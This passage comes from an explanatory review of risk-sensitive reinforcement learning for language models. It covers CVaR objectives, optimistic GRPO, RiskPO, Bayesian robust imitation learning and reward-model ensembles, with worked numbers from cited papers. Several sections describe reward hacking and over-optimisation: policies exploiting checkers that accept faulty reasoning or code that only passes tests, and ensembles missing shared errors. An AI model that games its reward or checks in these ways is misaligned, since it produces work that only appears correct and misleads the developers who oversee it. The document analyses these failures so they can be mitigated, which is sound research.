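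Average scores also rose, which is odd because ordinary training optimizes the average directly. Either ordinary training had not finished, or CVaR training moved the policy further from the reference policy. The second explanation fits the 4% to 7% rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, here a fixed set of positive or non-toxic human texts. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the rise to more aggressive adjustments. On film reviews, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Diversity hardly changed. The ratio of distinct words to text length fell from 0.887 to 0.874, and the ratio for word pairs stayed at 0.966.

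These scores don't measure whether a continuation makes sense after its prompt. One prompt described a film as awful and its plot as stupid, and ended with "The acting". The CVaR-trained model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This scored 0.69, while the ordinary model's continuation scored −1.50.

### Hard prompts and unlucky samples

A low score can come from a hard prompt or from an unlucky sample. Suppose half of all episodes use a hard prompt, on which every response scores 0. The other half use an easy prompt, on which 90% of responses score 10 and the rest score 1. At α = 0.2, CVaR over a large batch averages the worst fifth of responses, which all come from the hard prompt, so the rare bad responses to the easy prompt have no effect on training. If the developer instead computes CVaR separately for each prompt, the easy prompt's CVaR is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5, and eliminating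 its bad responses would raise this to 10.

Chaudhary and colleagues generate one response per prompt and select across the batch, so their method mostly gives hard prompts more training. Their tail scores are also averages over responses to hard prompts. The results therefore provide little evidence about how often the model gives a terrible answer to an ordinary prompt. Such answers may be the greater danger for a model that answers similar questions millions of times.

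### One model with an adjustable risk level

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes the tail for each prompt and trains a single model for many values of α, so that whoever deploys the model can choose how cautious it is without retraining it. The objective is CVaR averaged over prompts and risk levels, and each response's score includes the KL penalty.

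Each training step takes eight prompts, draws a risk level α for each from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and samples 32 responses per prompt. The worst tenth of 32 responses is only about three, which gives a noisy estimate of the tail, so a small network learns to predict the threshold b in the CVaR formula from the prompt and α. As in the return-capping method described earlier, responses above the threshold all count the same, but they still contribute because training shifts probability towards them and away from the worst responses.

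To make behaviour depend on α, Liu and colleagues freeze the original weights and add five sets of small adjustments to the attention layers, where the model combines information from different parts of the text. A small separate network turns α into five weights that sum to one, and the model applies the weighted average of the adjustments. This adds about 1% to the parameter count of Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. Writing the desired α into the prompt gave weaker control.

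The main safety test sampled 64 responses to each prompt, scored them with a model that rates harmfulness, and averaged the scores of the least safe fraction α. It used four risk levels that the adjustable model had not seen in training.

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Separate model for each α | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
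| One model trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One model trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Mixture of two fixed models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |

The adjustable model nearly matches a separate model for each level, and changing its setting matters. When Liu and colleagues raised the setting from 0.16 to 0.46, the average over the worst fifth of responses fell from 8.55 to 6.12. Yet the fixed model trained at α = 0.1 is within 0.1 of the best result in every column, so caution barely lowers scores on this task and there is little reason to reduce it. There is more reason to do so on film reviews, where the model trained at 0.1 scored 0.79 at α = 0.8 and the one trained at 0.9 scored 0.89. At α = 0.2, their scores were 0.66 and 0.29. But the standard deviations across runs were about 0.25, so it is uncertain how much caution lowers the score at α = 0.8.

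The mixture in the last row averages the outputs of two fixed models before sampling, and Liu and colleagues explain why this works poorly. Suppose a cautious model refuses 98% of the time, a permissive one answers fully 98% of the time, and each gives a careful partial answer 1% of the time. An equal mixture gives the partial answer less than 5% of the time, even though that answer may be the right one at an intermediate risk level.

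The fixed models use the method of Chaudhary and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues describe as taking the tail for each prompt. The published algorithm, however, selects across prompts. If the fixed models follow that algorithm, training and testing used different tails. The fixed models still did as well as the adjustable model at the same risk level, so the difference between the tails may have mattered little on these tasks.

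Results for larger models need independent replication. All 20 safety scores of the fixed models are exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M, and 0.11 or 0.12 higher for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than for Pythia-70M. Scores from separately trained models of such different sizes would not normally differ by a constant.

It is also unclear who should set α in an adjustable model, and to what value. Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure for choosing it in other fields that use CVaR. They recommend restricting users to a tested range in high-stakes settings, because a user could choose a high α to get less cautious answers. In one of their examples, the model is asked how to make a poison to kill a boss. It refuses at both α = 0.2 and α = 0.8. At 0.2 it also suggests other ways to deal with the problem, while at 0.8 it adds that anyone attempting to make a poison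 should have professional supervision.

### Why the average can narrow a reasoning model

Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions. A correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is the fraction of correct responses. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time. If training made it always solve the first and never the second, the average would stay at 0.5. But with eight independent tries at each problem, the original model would solve each at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.996, while the new model would still solve only the first.

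Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If each response is independently correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that the model solves on 2% of tries has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@32 of 48%.

Ordinary training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on six maths benchmarks. Average pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 11.8%, but pass@32 fell from 27.9% to 21.0%. The trained model was more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it solved fewer problems within 32 attempts.

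Jiang and colleagues trace the problem to the pre-trained model, which already concentrates on a few kinds of solution. Policy gradients then strengthen the responses the model samples often, provided they beat the average reward. Suppose responses A, B and C earn rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the model gives them with probabilities 0.01, 0.9 and 0.09. The average reward is 0.55, which A exceeds by 0.45 and B by 0.05. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, the update to each number is proportional to the response's probability times its gap from the average. That product is 0.0045 for A and 0.045 for B. Since probabilities must sum to one, the much larger increase for B makes A less likely, even though A is the best response.

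Jiang and colleagues prove that such starting points exist whenever some response is neither the best nor the worst. They also ran a test with 100 possible actions, starting from a policy concentrated around an action with a reward of 0.6. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, although the best action had a reward of 1.

### Eight samples with two correct answers

Their alternative is the optimistic entropic objective, λ log E[exp(r/λ)], applied to the responses for each prompt. Only the weight of each sample in the policy gradient changes. In its simplest form, GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each a weight equal to its reward minus the group average. (The original version also divides by the standard deviation.) The optimistic weight is

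λ · ( exp(r_i/λ) / [average of exp(r_j/λ) over the group] − 1 ),

which approaches the ordinary weight as λ grows.

For eight samples, two of them correct, and λ = 0.5, the exponential is e² ≈ 7.39 for a correct sample and 1 for a wrong one, so the group average is (2 × 7.39 + 6)/8 ≈ 2.60. Each correct sample has a weight of 0.5 × (7.39/2.60 − 1) ≈ 0.92, and each wrong one has a weight of 0.5 × (1/2.60 − 1) ≈ −0.31. The table compares these weights with the ordinary ones, and with those for an easier problem that has six correct samples.

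| Group | Objective | Each correct sample | Each wrong sample | Total size of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 correct | average | 0.75 | −0.25 | 3.00 |
| 2 of 8 correct | optimistic | 0.92 | −0.31 | 3.69 |
| 6 of 8 correct | average | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.00 |
| 6 of 8 correct | optimistic | 0.14 | −0.41 | 1.65 |

With two correct samples out of eight, each correct sample counts three times as much as each wrong one under both objectives, because the weights in a group sum to zero. When rewards are only 0 or 1, optimism therefore changes how much the whole group counts but not the balance within it. It gives the hard problem 2.2 times the influence of the easy one, when the two had equal influence before. If all eight samples are wrong, every weight is zero under either objective, so optimism does not help with a problem that the model never solves.

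With graded rewards, the balance within a group also changes. In the example with responses A, B and C, setting λ = 0.25 makes the updates 0.0104 for A and 0.0099 for B, and the probability of A now rises. In the test with 100 actions, training escaped from 0.6 and reached the best action when λ was 0.25 or less.

Very small values of λ slow learning. At λ = 0.125, the hard problem has three times the influence of the easy one, but the total weights shrink to 1.50 and 0.50. Jiang and colleagues prove that, beyond some level of optimism, each further increase makes the best response gain probability more slowly. They recommend λ = 0.5, which they write as a risk parameter of 2.

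They tested the method on five language models. The table gives pass@1 and pass@32, in per cent, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Optimistic GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Pass@32 improved by three to five points with no real loss in pass@1. Five of the six benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so a few problems can account for much of a difference, but the direction was consistent across models. Jiang and colleagues also compared answers problem by problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The optimistic model at least occasionally solved 8% of the problems that the GRPO model never solved in 1,024 tries, while 3% changed in the opposite direction. It also occasionally failed some problems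 that the GRPO model always solved.

Two rival methods that directly optimise pass@k got higher pass@32 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 49.8% and 51.0%, but lower pass@1, about 26%. Jiang and colleagues explain that such methods often stop learning from a problem once the model solves it often enough, whereas the optimistic weights in their own method become small but not zero. With several hundred tries per problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B did no better after optimistic training than before it. The best policy may have been too far from the starting one.

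### RiskPO and the low tail over questions

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, also wanted to stop reasoning models from narrowing, but they chose a pessimistic objective. A single 0-or-1 reward has almost no tail, so they group questions into bundles of five and score each bundle by its number of correct answers. The objective gives a weight of 1.5 to bundles in the lowest fifth of scores, 1 to those in the middle three-fifths, and 0 to those in the top fifth.

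Every response in a bundle receives the same weight in the policy gradient. Suppose the lowest fifth of bundles ends at a score of 1 and the top fifth starts at 4. The paper's formula then gives a weight of 0 to a bundle that scores 4 or 5, −2 to one that scores 2, and −4.5 to one that scores 0. No bundle gets a positive weight, so training works by making the responses in low-scoring bundles less likely.

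Ren and colleagues argue that bundles also provide a signal on problems where every response is wrong and GRPO provides none. That signal is weak because wrong responses all add 0 to their bundles, so their weights differ only through luck on the other four questions. These differences should roughly cancel out over many bundles.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with RiskPO averaged 46.7% pass@1 on six hard maths benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, the best of the other methods. The largest gains over DAPO were on the AIME competition, where the 6.7-point difference on the 2024 problems amounts to two problems out of 30. On two other benchmarks, RiskPO's lead over GRPO in pass@k grew as k rose from 1 to 16. During training, average reward was almost the same for RiskPO and GRPO, but RiskPO did better in the lower tail and kept more entropy, a measure of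 how widely the model spreads its choices.

Bundling seems to matter as much as the risk measure. RiskPO averaged 68.3% on two easier benchmarks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Removing the bundles lowered its average to 65.8%, below GRPO's, and removing the extra weight on the lowest fifth lowered it to 67.2%.

Ren and colleagues also reversed the objective, giving extra weight to the highest-scoring bundles and none to the lowest. Entropy fell sharply, and accuracy on one benchmark rose from 52% to 54%, while the pessimistic version reached 56%. They conclude that optimism makes narrowing worse. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, but the two papers apply risk to different distributions.

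| Method | Results it compares | End it emphasises | What gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic GRPO | responses to one problem | high | problems with few correct responses |
| RiskPO | bundles of different problems | low | bundles with few correct responses |
| RiskPO reversed | bundles of different problems | high | bundles with many correct responses |

A high-scoring bundle consists mostly of easy problems, so favouring it strengthens what the model already knows. A correct response to a hard problem is also a high result, but only compared with other responses to the same problem. Both successful methods direct training towards hard problems, one by favouring the best results and the other by favouring the worst.

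### Successes that only fool the checker

A program that checks answers may accept a correct final number reached by faulty reasoning, or code that passes the tests without doing the job. Pass@k is especially sensitive to such mistakes. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of responses to a problem that the model can't solve, pass@1 is 1% but pass@32 is 28%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1,024 of 64%. Part of an improvement at very high k could therefore come from more varied guesses.

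The optimistic objective probably also speeds up the learning of such exploits. This is an inference from the weights, since Jiang and colleagues didn't test a faulty checker. If only one of eight responses passes, and it does so by fooling the checker, its weight is 0.875 in ordinary GRPO and 1.55 in the optimistic version at λ = 0.5. The increase is largest on problems the model rarely solves, where an exploit is most likely to be the only success.

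RiskPO's pessimism does not obviously protect against exploits, because an exploit raises a bundle's score just as a real solution does, and it counts most in the lowest-scoring bundles. A developer using either method could inspect the rare successes on hard problems before training on them, since an error there has the greatest effect.

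## How can a policy be made cautious about a reward that may be wrong?

The objectives in the previous section treat every score as correct, so a response that fools the checker counts as a success. The same risk measures can also account for uncertainty about the reward function. Several reward functions may fit the same human judgements, and a policy has a different average return under each. If each reward function has a probability, these average returns form a distribution, which a risk measure reduces to one number. In the example of the lottery whose prize is a painting, this corresponds to asking more appraisers what the painting is worth instead of drawing more tickets.

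### A posterior over reward functions

Researchers in robotics used this idea before it reached language models. In imitation learning, an agent sees demonstrations of a task and has to infer what the demonstrator wanted. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and gives more weight to those under which the demonstrations make sense. The result is a posterior distribution. Earlier methods then optimised either the average reward function or the worst plausible one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise called BROIL:

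maximise w · E[ J(π, R) ] + (1 − w) · CVaR_α[ J(π, R) ].

Here R is a reward function drawn from the posterior, J(π, R) is the policy's expected return under R, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Since J already averages over randomness in the environment, the CVaR term reflects only uncertainty about the reward. A robot vacuum that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can use a high w, while a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road needs a low one.

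For a fixed reward function R, the return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. With a finite sample of reward functions, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR therefore turns the problem into a linear program. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

One of their tests used a factory machine that ages through four states, in each of which the owner can replace parts at a roughly known cost or do nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost is uncertain, with a tail that grows as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and computed CVaR over the worst 1%. At w = 1, the best policy never repairs the machine. At w = 0, it always repairs in the oldest state and sometimes repairs in the two middle ones. Intermediate values of w gave up a little average return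 for a large improvement in CVaR.

Another test showed that the cautious choice depends on what the agent's return is compared with. The agent saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. The demonstrator walked only on white cells and never visited the top right corner, from which the shortest way out crosses red cells. An agent that optimised the mean took this shortcut. An agent that optimised only CVaR still crossed one red cell, because white cells are also costly under some plausible reward functions, which makes a long detour risky too. When Brown and colleagues applied CVaR to the agent's return minus the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red cells entirely, because crossing them would leave it far behind the demonstrator if they were very costly.

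The linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements. Its algorithm runs the current policy, scores every run under each sampled reward function and finds the reward functions under which the policy does worst. In the update, each of these has weight w + (1 − w)/α, and each of the others has weight w. At w = 0.8 and α = 0.05, the weights are 4.8 and 0.8, so a reward function in the worst 5% counts six times as much as one outside it. Scoring each run many times takes more computation but no extra runs.

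In one experiment, a simulated robot was supposed to pick up trash and keep out of a grey border area. It had to learn both goals from three comparisons between demonstrations. The table shows the results for four methods, averaged over ten training runs.

| What the method optimises | Trash collected | Steps in grey area |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Mean of the posterior | 1.6 | 1.2 |
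| A single learned reward, with CVaR over episodes | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Mean and CVaR over the posterior | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The method in the third row guards against unlucky episodes but not against errors in its learned reward, and it collected the least trash. The best-fitting reward function had a small positive weight on being in the white area, and Javed and colleagues suggest that the method's policy mostly stayed there to collect that reward. Many other reward functions in the posterior penalised the white area, so a policy that hedged across them had to pick up trash as well.

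On the Atari game Boxing, the same approach scored 23.9, while none of the five other methods exceeded 1.7. These comparisons somewhat overstate its advantage because they use the best value of w. Training with pure caution (w = 0) gave a lower mean and a lower CVaR than training at w = 0.2 in a navigation task where crossing a grey region was worth 5 on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 500. Javed and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimisation. Replacing CVaR with the entropic measure gave similar results.

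The learned reward functions in these experiments had only two or three adjustable weights, which makes a posterior easy to sample. They also show the limit of the guarantee, since CVaR over the sample does not account for something that matters if every sampled reward function omits it.

### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model for text has millions or billions of parameters, so developers usually replace the posterior with an ensemble, a handful of reward models trained separately. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_k that the members give to a response:

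- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus c times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judgement. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data but with different random seeds. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The main results come from ensembles whose members had 44 million parameters each.

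For best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. Using the minimum or the variance rule led to no over-optimisation in either case. Using the mean led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, because one member that scores a bad response very highly can raise the average.

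Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no visible loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed β = 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably. With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble rose about 2.5-fold while the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule, as the theory predicts.

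The minimum and the variance rule require the ensemble members' scores to be on a common scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each member's scores for that prompt may be shifted by a different constant. If one member scores every response to a prompt three points lower than the others, it may supply the minimum every time, and the ensemble is then no better than that member. They avoid this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

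All three rules also differ from BROIL because they combine scores separately for each response. Suppose two reward models score response A at 10 and 0, response B at 0 and 10, and response C at 4 and 4. The minimum scores are 0, 0 and 4, so C ranks highest. But a policy that gives A and B half the time each averages 5 under both reward models, so this mixture scores higher than C under an objective applied to the whole policy. Taking the minimum for each response is more cautious because it lets an adversary choose a different reward model for each response, just as the adversary in a rectangular ambiguity set can choose different transitions at each state. Combining scores for each response is also simpler, since it produces an ordinary reward that any algorithm can optimise. It may also suit a user who sees only one response and gains nothing from the average.

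### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance rule

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from the entropic risk measure. They treat the score of a response as a random variable r, whose distribution can come from an ensemble or from a reward model that outputs a distribution. An adversary may replace this distribution with another and pays λ for each unit of KL divergence. By the identity proved earlier, the worst case is

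r̃ = −λ log E[ exp(−r/λ) ],

and r̃ replaces the ordinary score in training. They call it the effective reward.

As before, r̃ approaches the mean as λ grows. For small λ, it helps to take the lowest score r_min out of the sum:

r̃ = r_min − λ log( (1/k) Σ exp(−(r_i − r_min)/λ) ).

As λ shrinks towards zero, every term with r_i above r_min vanishes, so the logarithm approaches log(m/k), where m is the number of members that give the lowest score. λ times the logarithm then goes to zero, and r̃ approaches r_min. The variance rule with c = 1/(2λ) is the mean-variance approximation to entropic risk, and this approximation is exact if r has a normal distribution.

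Hahami and colleagues illustrate the differences with an ensemble of ten in which eight members score a suspect response highly and two flag it. Suppose that the eight score it 1 and the two score it −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 0.64. The effective reward and the variance rule give these values:

| | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective reward | 0.57 | 0.18 | −0.84 |
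| Mean − variance/(2λ) | 0.57 | 0.28 | −2.6 |

At λ = 1, the adversary raises the combined weight on the two members that gave the suspect response low scores from 20% to 65%. A rival response that all ten members score at 0.3 would rank below the suspect response under the mean but above it under the effective reward.

At λ = 0.1, the variance rule gives −2.6, which is below every member's score. Training on it would favor a response that all ten members score at −2, even though every member scores the suspect response higher. Any weighted average of the members' scores would also rank the suspect response higher. Mean-variance objectives are not monotone in general, and the failure appears when λ is small compared with the spread of the scores (below 0.2 in this example).

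Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. The direct formula depends heavily on the lowest score when λ is small, and its estimate from a finite sample is on average less pessimistic than the true value. But the variance is also hard to estimate from a few members, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five. A safeguard they don't test would be to use the variance rule but never let the result fall below the lowest score.

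### Two coefficients with different jobs

Hahami and colleagues set λ equal to the KL coefficient β "for simplicity", which leaves developers one fewer setting to choose. However, β controls how far the policy may move from the reference policy, while λ controls how far the adversary may move from the ensemble's scores. A developer with an accurate reward model may want a small β, so that the policy can improve, and a large λ, because little caution is needed. If the two are equal, lowering β also makes the reward more pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues note that λ could instead be a multiple of β, with the factor set by the desired degree of pessimism.

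Coste and colleagues' experiments suggest that the factor can be far from 1. Some of their PPO runs used a variance coefficient of c = 0.1 with β = 0.01. Setting λ = β would have required c = 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50, 500 times as large. Their c corresponds to λ = 5, which is only mildly cautious.

Staying close to the reference policy is not always safe, either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models that train first on existing data and then on their own new responses. A larger conservatism coefficient in the first stage keeps the policy closer to the reference. The paper describes a case in which this led to more reward hacking in the second stage, through responses unlike the reward model's training data, although developers usually assume that it makes that stage safer.

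### Variance-aware training

Uncertainty can also enter through the KL penalty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that they gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Their method makes the penalty proportional to the variance σ² of a response's score:

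maximise E[ r̂(x, y) − β σ²(x, y) log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ].

With variance-aware training, the best policy is proportional to the reference policy multiplied by exp(r̂/(βσ²)), where r̂ is the estimated reward and σ² is its variance. A response therefore needs a high estimated reward relative to its variance to gain much probability. Suppose β = 1, response A has an estimated reward of 2 and a variance of 1, and response B has an estimated reward of 3 and a variance of 4. If the reference policy gives them equal probability, ordinary training makes B 2.7 times as likely as A, while variance-aware training makes A 3.5 times as likely as B.

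That formula wrongly favours uncertainty when scores are negative. A score of −1 becomes −0.25 if the variance is 4, which makes a bad response more attractive. The exact solution replaces r̂ with r̂ − m, up to a constant factor, where m makes the probabilities sum to one. Because σ² differs between responses, m doesn't cancel. With this correction, high variance pulls a response's probability back towards a fixed multiple of its reference probability, whether its score is above or below m. Subtracting a variance penalty from the reward, by contrast, always lowers the probability of an uncertain response relative to a certain one with the same mean score.

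*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) deals with negative scores by subtracting an average score before dividing by the variance, much as the exact solution subtracts m. It also estimates the uncertainty of each reward from the other members of the ensemble, so that an error in a score can't distort the correction applied to that score.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. The table shows four of these combinations, with ordinary training on the left of each arrow.

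| Language model and reward source | Variance of reward across policies | Policies worse than the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble of ten | 0.076 → 0.012 | 29% → 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.18 → 0.02 | 36% → 7% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 → 0.04 | 48% → 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 → 0.02 | 29% → 24% |

Average rewards did not differ significantly in any of the seven combinations, but fewer training runs ended with a policy worse than the starting one.

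The lower variance in the table is weak evidence by itself. If σ² is above 1 for most responses, the method has a stronger KL penalty overall, and any policy that moves less from its starting point will vary less. The last column is more informative, because a smaller step in the wrong direction still makes the policy worse. A comparison with ordinary training at a higher β would separate the effect of a stronger overall penalty from the effect of varying the penalty with uncertainty. Banerjee and colleagues found that the method's advantage shrinks when uncertainty is similar for all responses, which is expected because a constant σ² only rescales β.

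Only the GPT-2 experiment tests errors in a learned reward. In the other six experiments, a language model gave each text an interval for its aesthetic value. Training used random draws from that interval, and the "true" reward was its midpoint, so the errors were random noise around a value that was correct by construction. The theory similarly assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent between responses. But if a reward model favours length, its errors on two long answers are not independent.

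### Errors that all members share

Every rule described so far relies on disagreement among the members. If all ten members score a response at 1 and its true value is −1, then the mean, the minimum, the CVaR and the effective reward are all 1, whatever the value of λ or α. The adversary can only reweight the scores the members give. For the same reason, a KL ball cannot include an event absent from the data.

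The spread of an ensemble's scores can also miss most of the error when its members' errors are only partly shared. Suppose each member's error has a shared component with variance 1 and an independent component with variance 0.25. The spread reflects only the independent component. Averaging ten members reduces the total error variance from 1.25 to 1.025, and adding more members would barely reduce it further.

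Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much real reward models share errors. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each model five times on each task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they ranked a different one highest more than half the time.

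Ensembles of reward models pretrained with different seeds worked best. For summaries of Reddit posts, choosing the best of many samples with such an ensemble beat the starting policy on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The choice of aggregation rule made only a small difference and mattered less than varying the pretraining seeds. Taking the mean score was usually best or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse, though cautious rules did slightly better on the summaries when the reward models were small.

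Some errors survived in every ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes in behaviour that reinforcement learning amplified and that ensembles didn't prevent:

- Assistants formatted about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied passages about twice as long from the source.
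- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

The preference data showed no preference for lists and only a slight one for longer summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. They note that their conclusions are more negative than those of Coste and colleagues. Their results are the better guide to practice because their preference data came from people instead of a gold model, though their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters and are now old.

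An alternative, which doesn't require reward models to disagree, is to measure how unusual a response is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this in best-of-n sampling by subtracting a learned uncertainty term from the reward. The method works as long as this term is small for the policy's typical responses and large for atypical ones. It could catch a summary far longer than any in the training data, even if every reward model scores it highly. It would probably miss the lists, because 8% of ordinary responses contain one, so a single list is not unusual. The problem is how often the trained policy uses lists, and scoring responses individually can't detect this. The method could also penalise a response that is atypical because it is very good.

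### Calibration and heavy tails

Even when ensemble members disagree, the amount of disagreement has to match the likely error. If the ensemble's standard deviation is half the true error, the variance penalty is only a quarter as large as it should be, because variance is the square of standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the labels. The recorded label may be the same whether 51% or 99% of people prefer one response, so a reward model trained on such labels loses information about confidence. They recommend keeping graded labels, which an AI judge can supply by stating its confidence, and training with a loss such as the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome.

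The source of the uncertainty also matters. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty due to randomness in the data, such as differences in people's preferences, from uncertainty due to what the reward model has not learned. It notes that the two are hard to tell apart. More data would reduce only the second kind. A penalty on both would discourage jokes, which some people love and others dislike, as well as responses the reward model has not learned to score.

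Good uncertainty estimates can take extra compute, since an ensemble of five means training and running five reward models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore looks for an estimate that developers can add to a single trained reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate uncertainty, using a common score for accuracy and calibration, but warns that the score may miss things that matter for later use. A reward model that scores well may still fail once a policy has moved far from the test data.

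Heavy tails can make the effective reward minus infinity even when the distribution is calibrated. This happens if the probability of very low scores falls more slowly than exponentially, as it does for Student's t-distribution, because E[exp(−r/λ)] is then infinite however large λ is. With an ensemble of ten, the effective reward is always finite, but the lowest scores dominate it. If the two scores of −1 in the earlier example were −10 instead, the effective reward at λ = 1 would fall from 0.18 to −8.4. The CVaR at α = 0.4, which averages the lowest four of the ten scores, would fall from 0 to −4.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for heavy-tailed cases because it is finite whenever the mean is. With only a few members, though, CVaR at a small α is just the lowest score.

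### When uncertainty raises the reward

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version of the effective reward, by a Bayesian argument that involves no adversary. It supposes that a response with reward r is "optimal" with probability exp(r/β), after shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. If r is uncertain, the probability that the response is optimal is the average, E[exp(r/β)]. As in the derivation of the log-sigmoid reward, conditioning the reference policy on optimality multiplies each reference probability by this average. Ordinary training multiplies it by exp(reward/β), so the effective reward must be

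β log E[ exp(r/β) ].

This is the optimistic counterpart of the entropic measure, with λ = β, and it is never below the mean. Uncertainty raises it because the exponential function is convex, so a chance that a response is excellent adds more to the average than an equal chance that it is poor subtracts.

The three versions correspond to three kinds of average. Training on a single reward model that gives a response the score r_i would multiply the response's reference probability by exp(r_i/β). In the example with ten members and β = 1, this factor is 2.72 for eight members and 0.37 for the other two. The optimistic version uses the arithmetic mean of these factors, 2.25. Training on the mean score uses the geometric mean, 1.82, and the pessimistic version with λ = β uses the harmonic mean, 1.19.

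Optimism becomes dangerous when β is small. Suppose two of the ten members score a response at 1 and the other eight score it at −1. Its mean reward is −0.6, but its optimistic reward at β = 0.1 is 0.84, which is higher than that of a response all ten members score at 0.8. Two mistaken members are then enough to make the policy favour a bad response, which is the failure the ensemble was meant to prevent.

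Bayesian reasoning alone doesn't require this optimism. A Bayesian who maximises expected reward minus the usual KL penalty needs only the mean score, because the objective is linear in the reward. The bonus for uncertainty comes from assuming that a response's probability of being optimal is exponential in its reward. This bonus can be useful while developers are still collecting labels, because it directs the policy towards responses on which the reward models disagree, and labelling those responses can show which models were right. If the reward models will never be updated, their errors remain and the policy continues to exploit them.

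## Does guarding against the worst possible reward make training too cautious?

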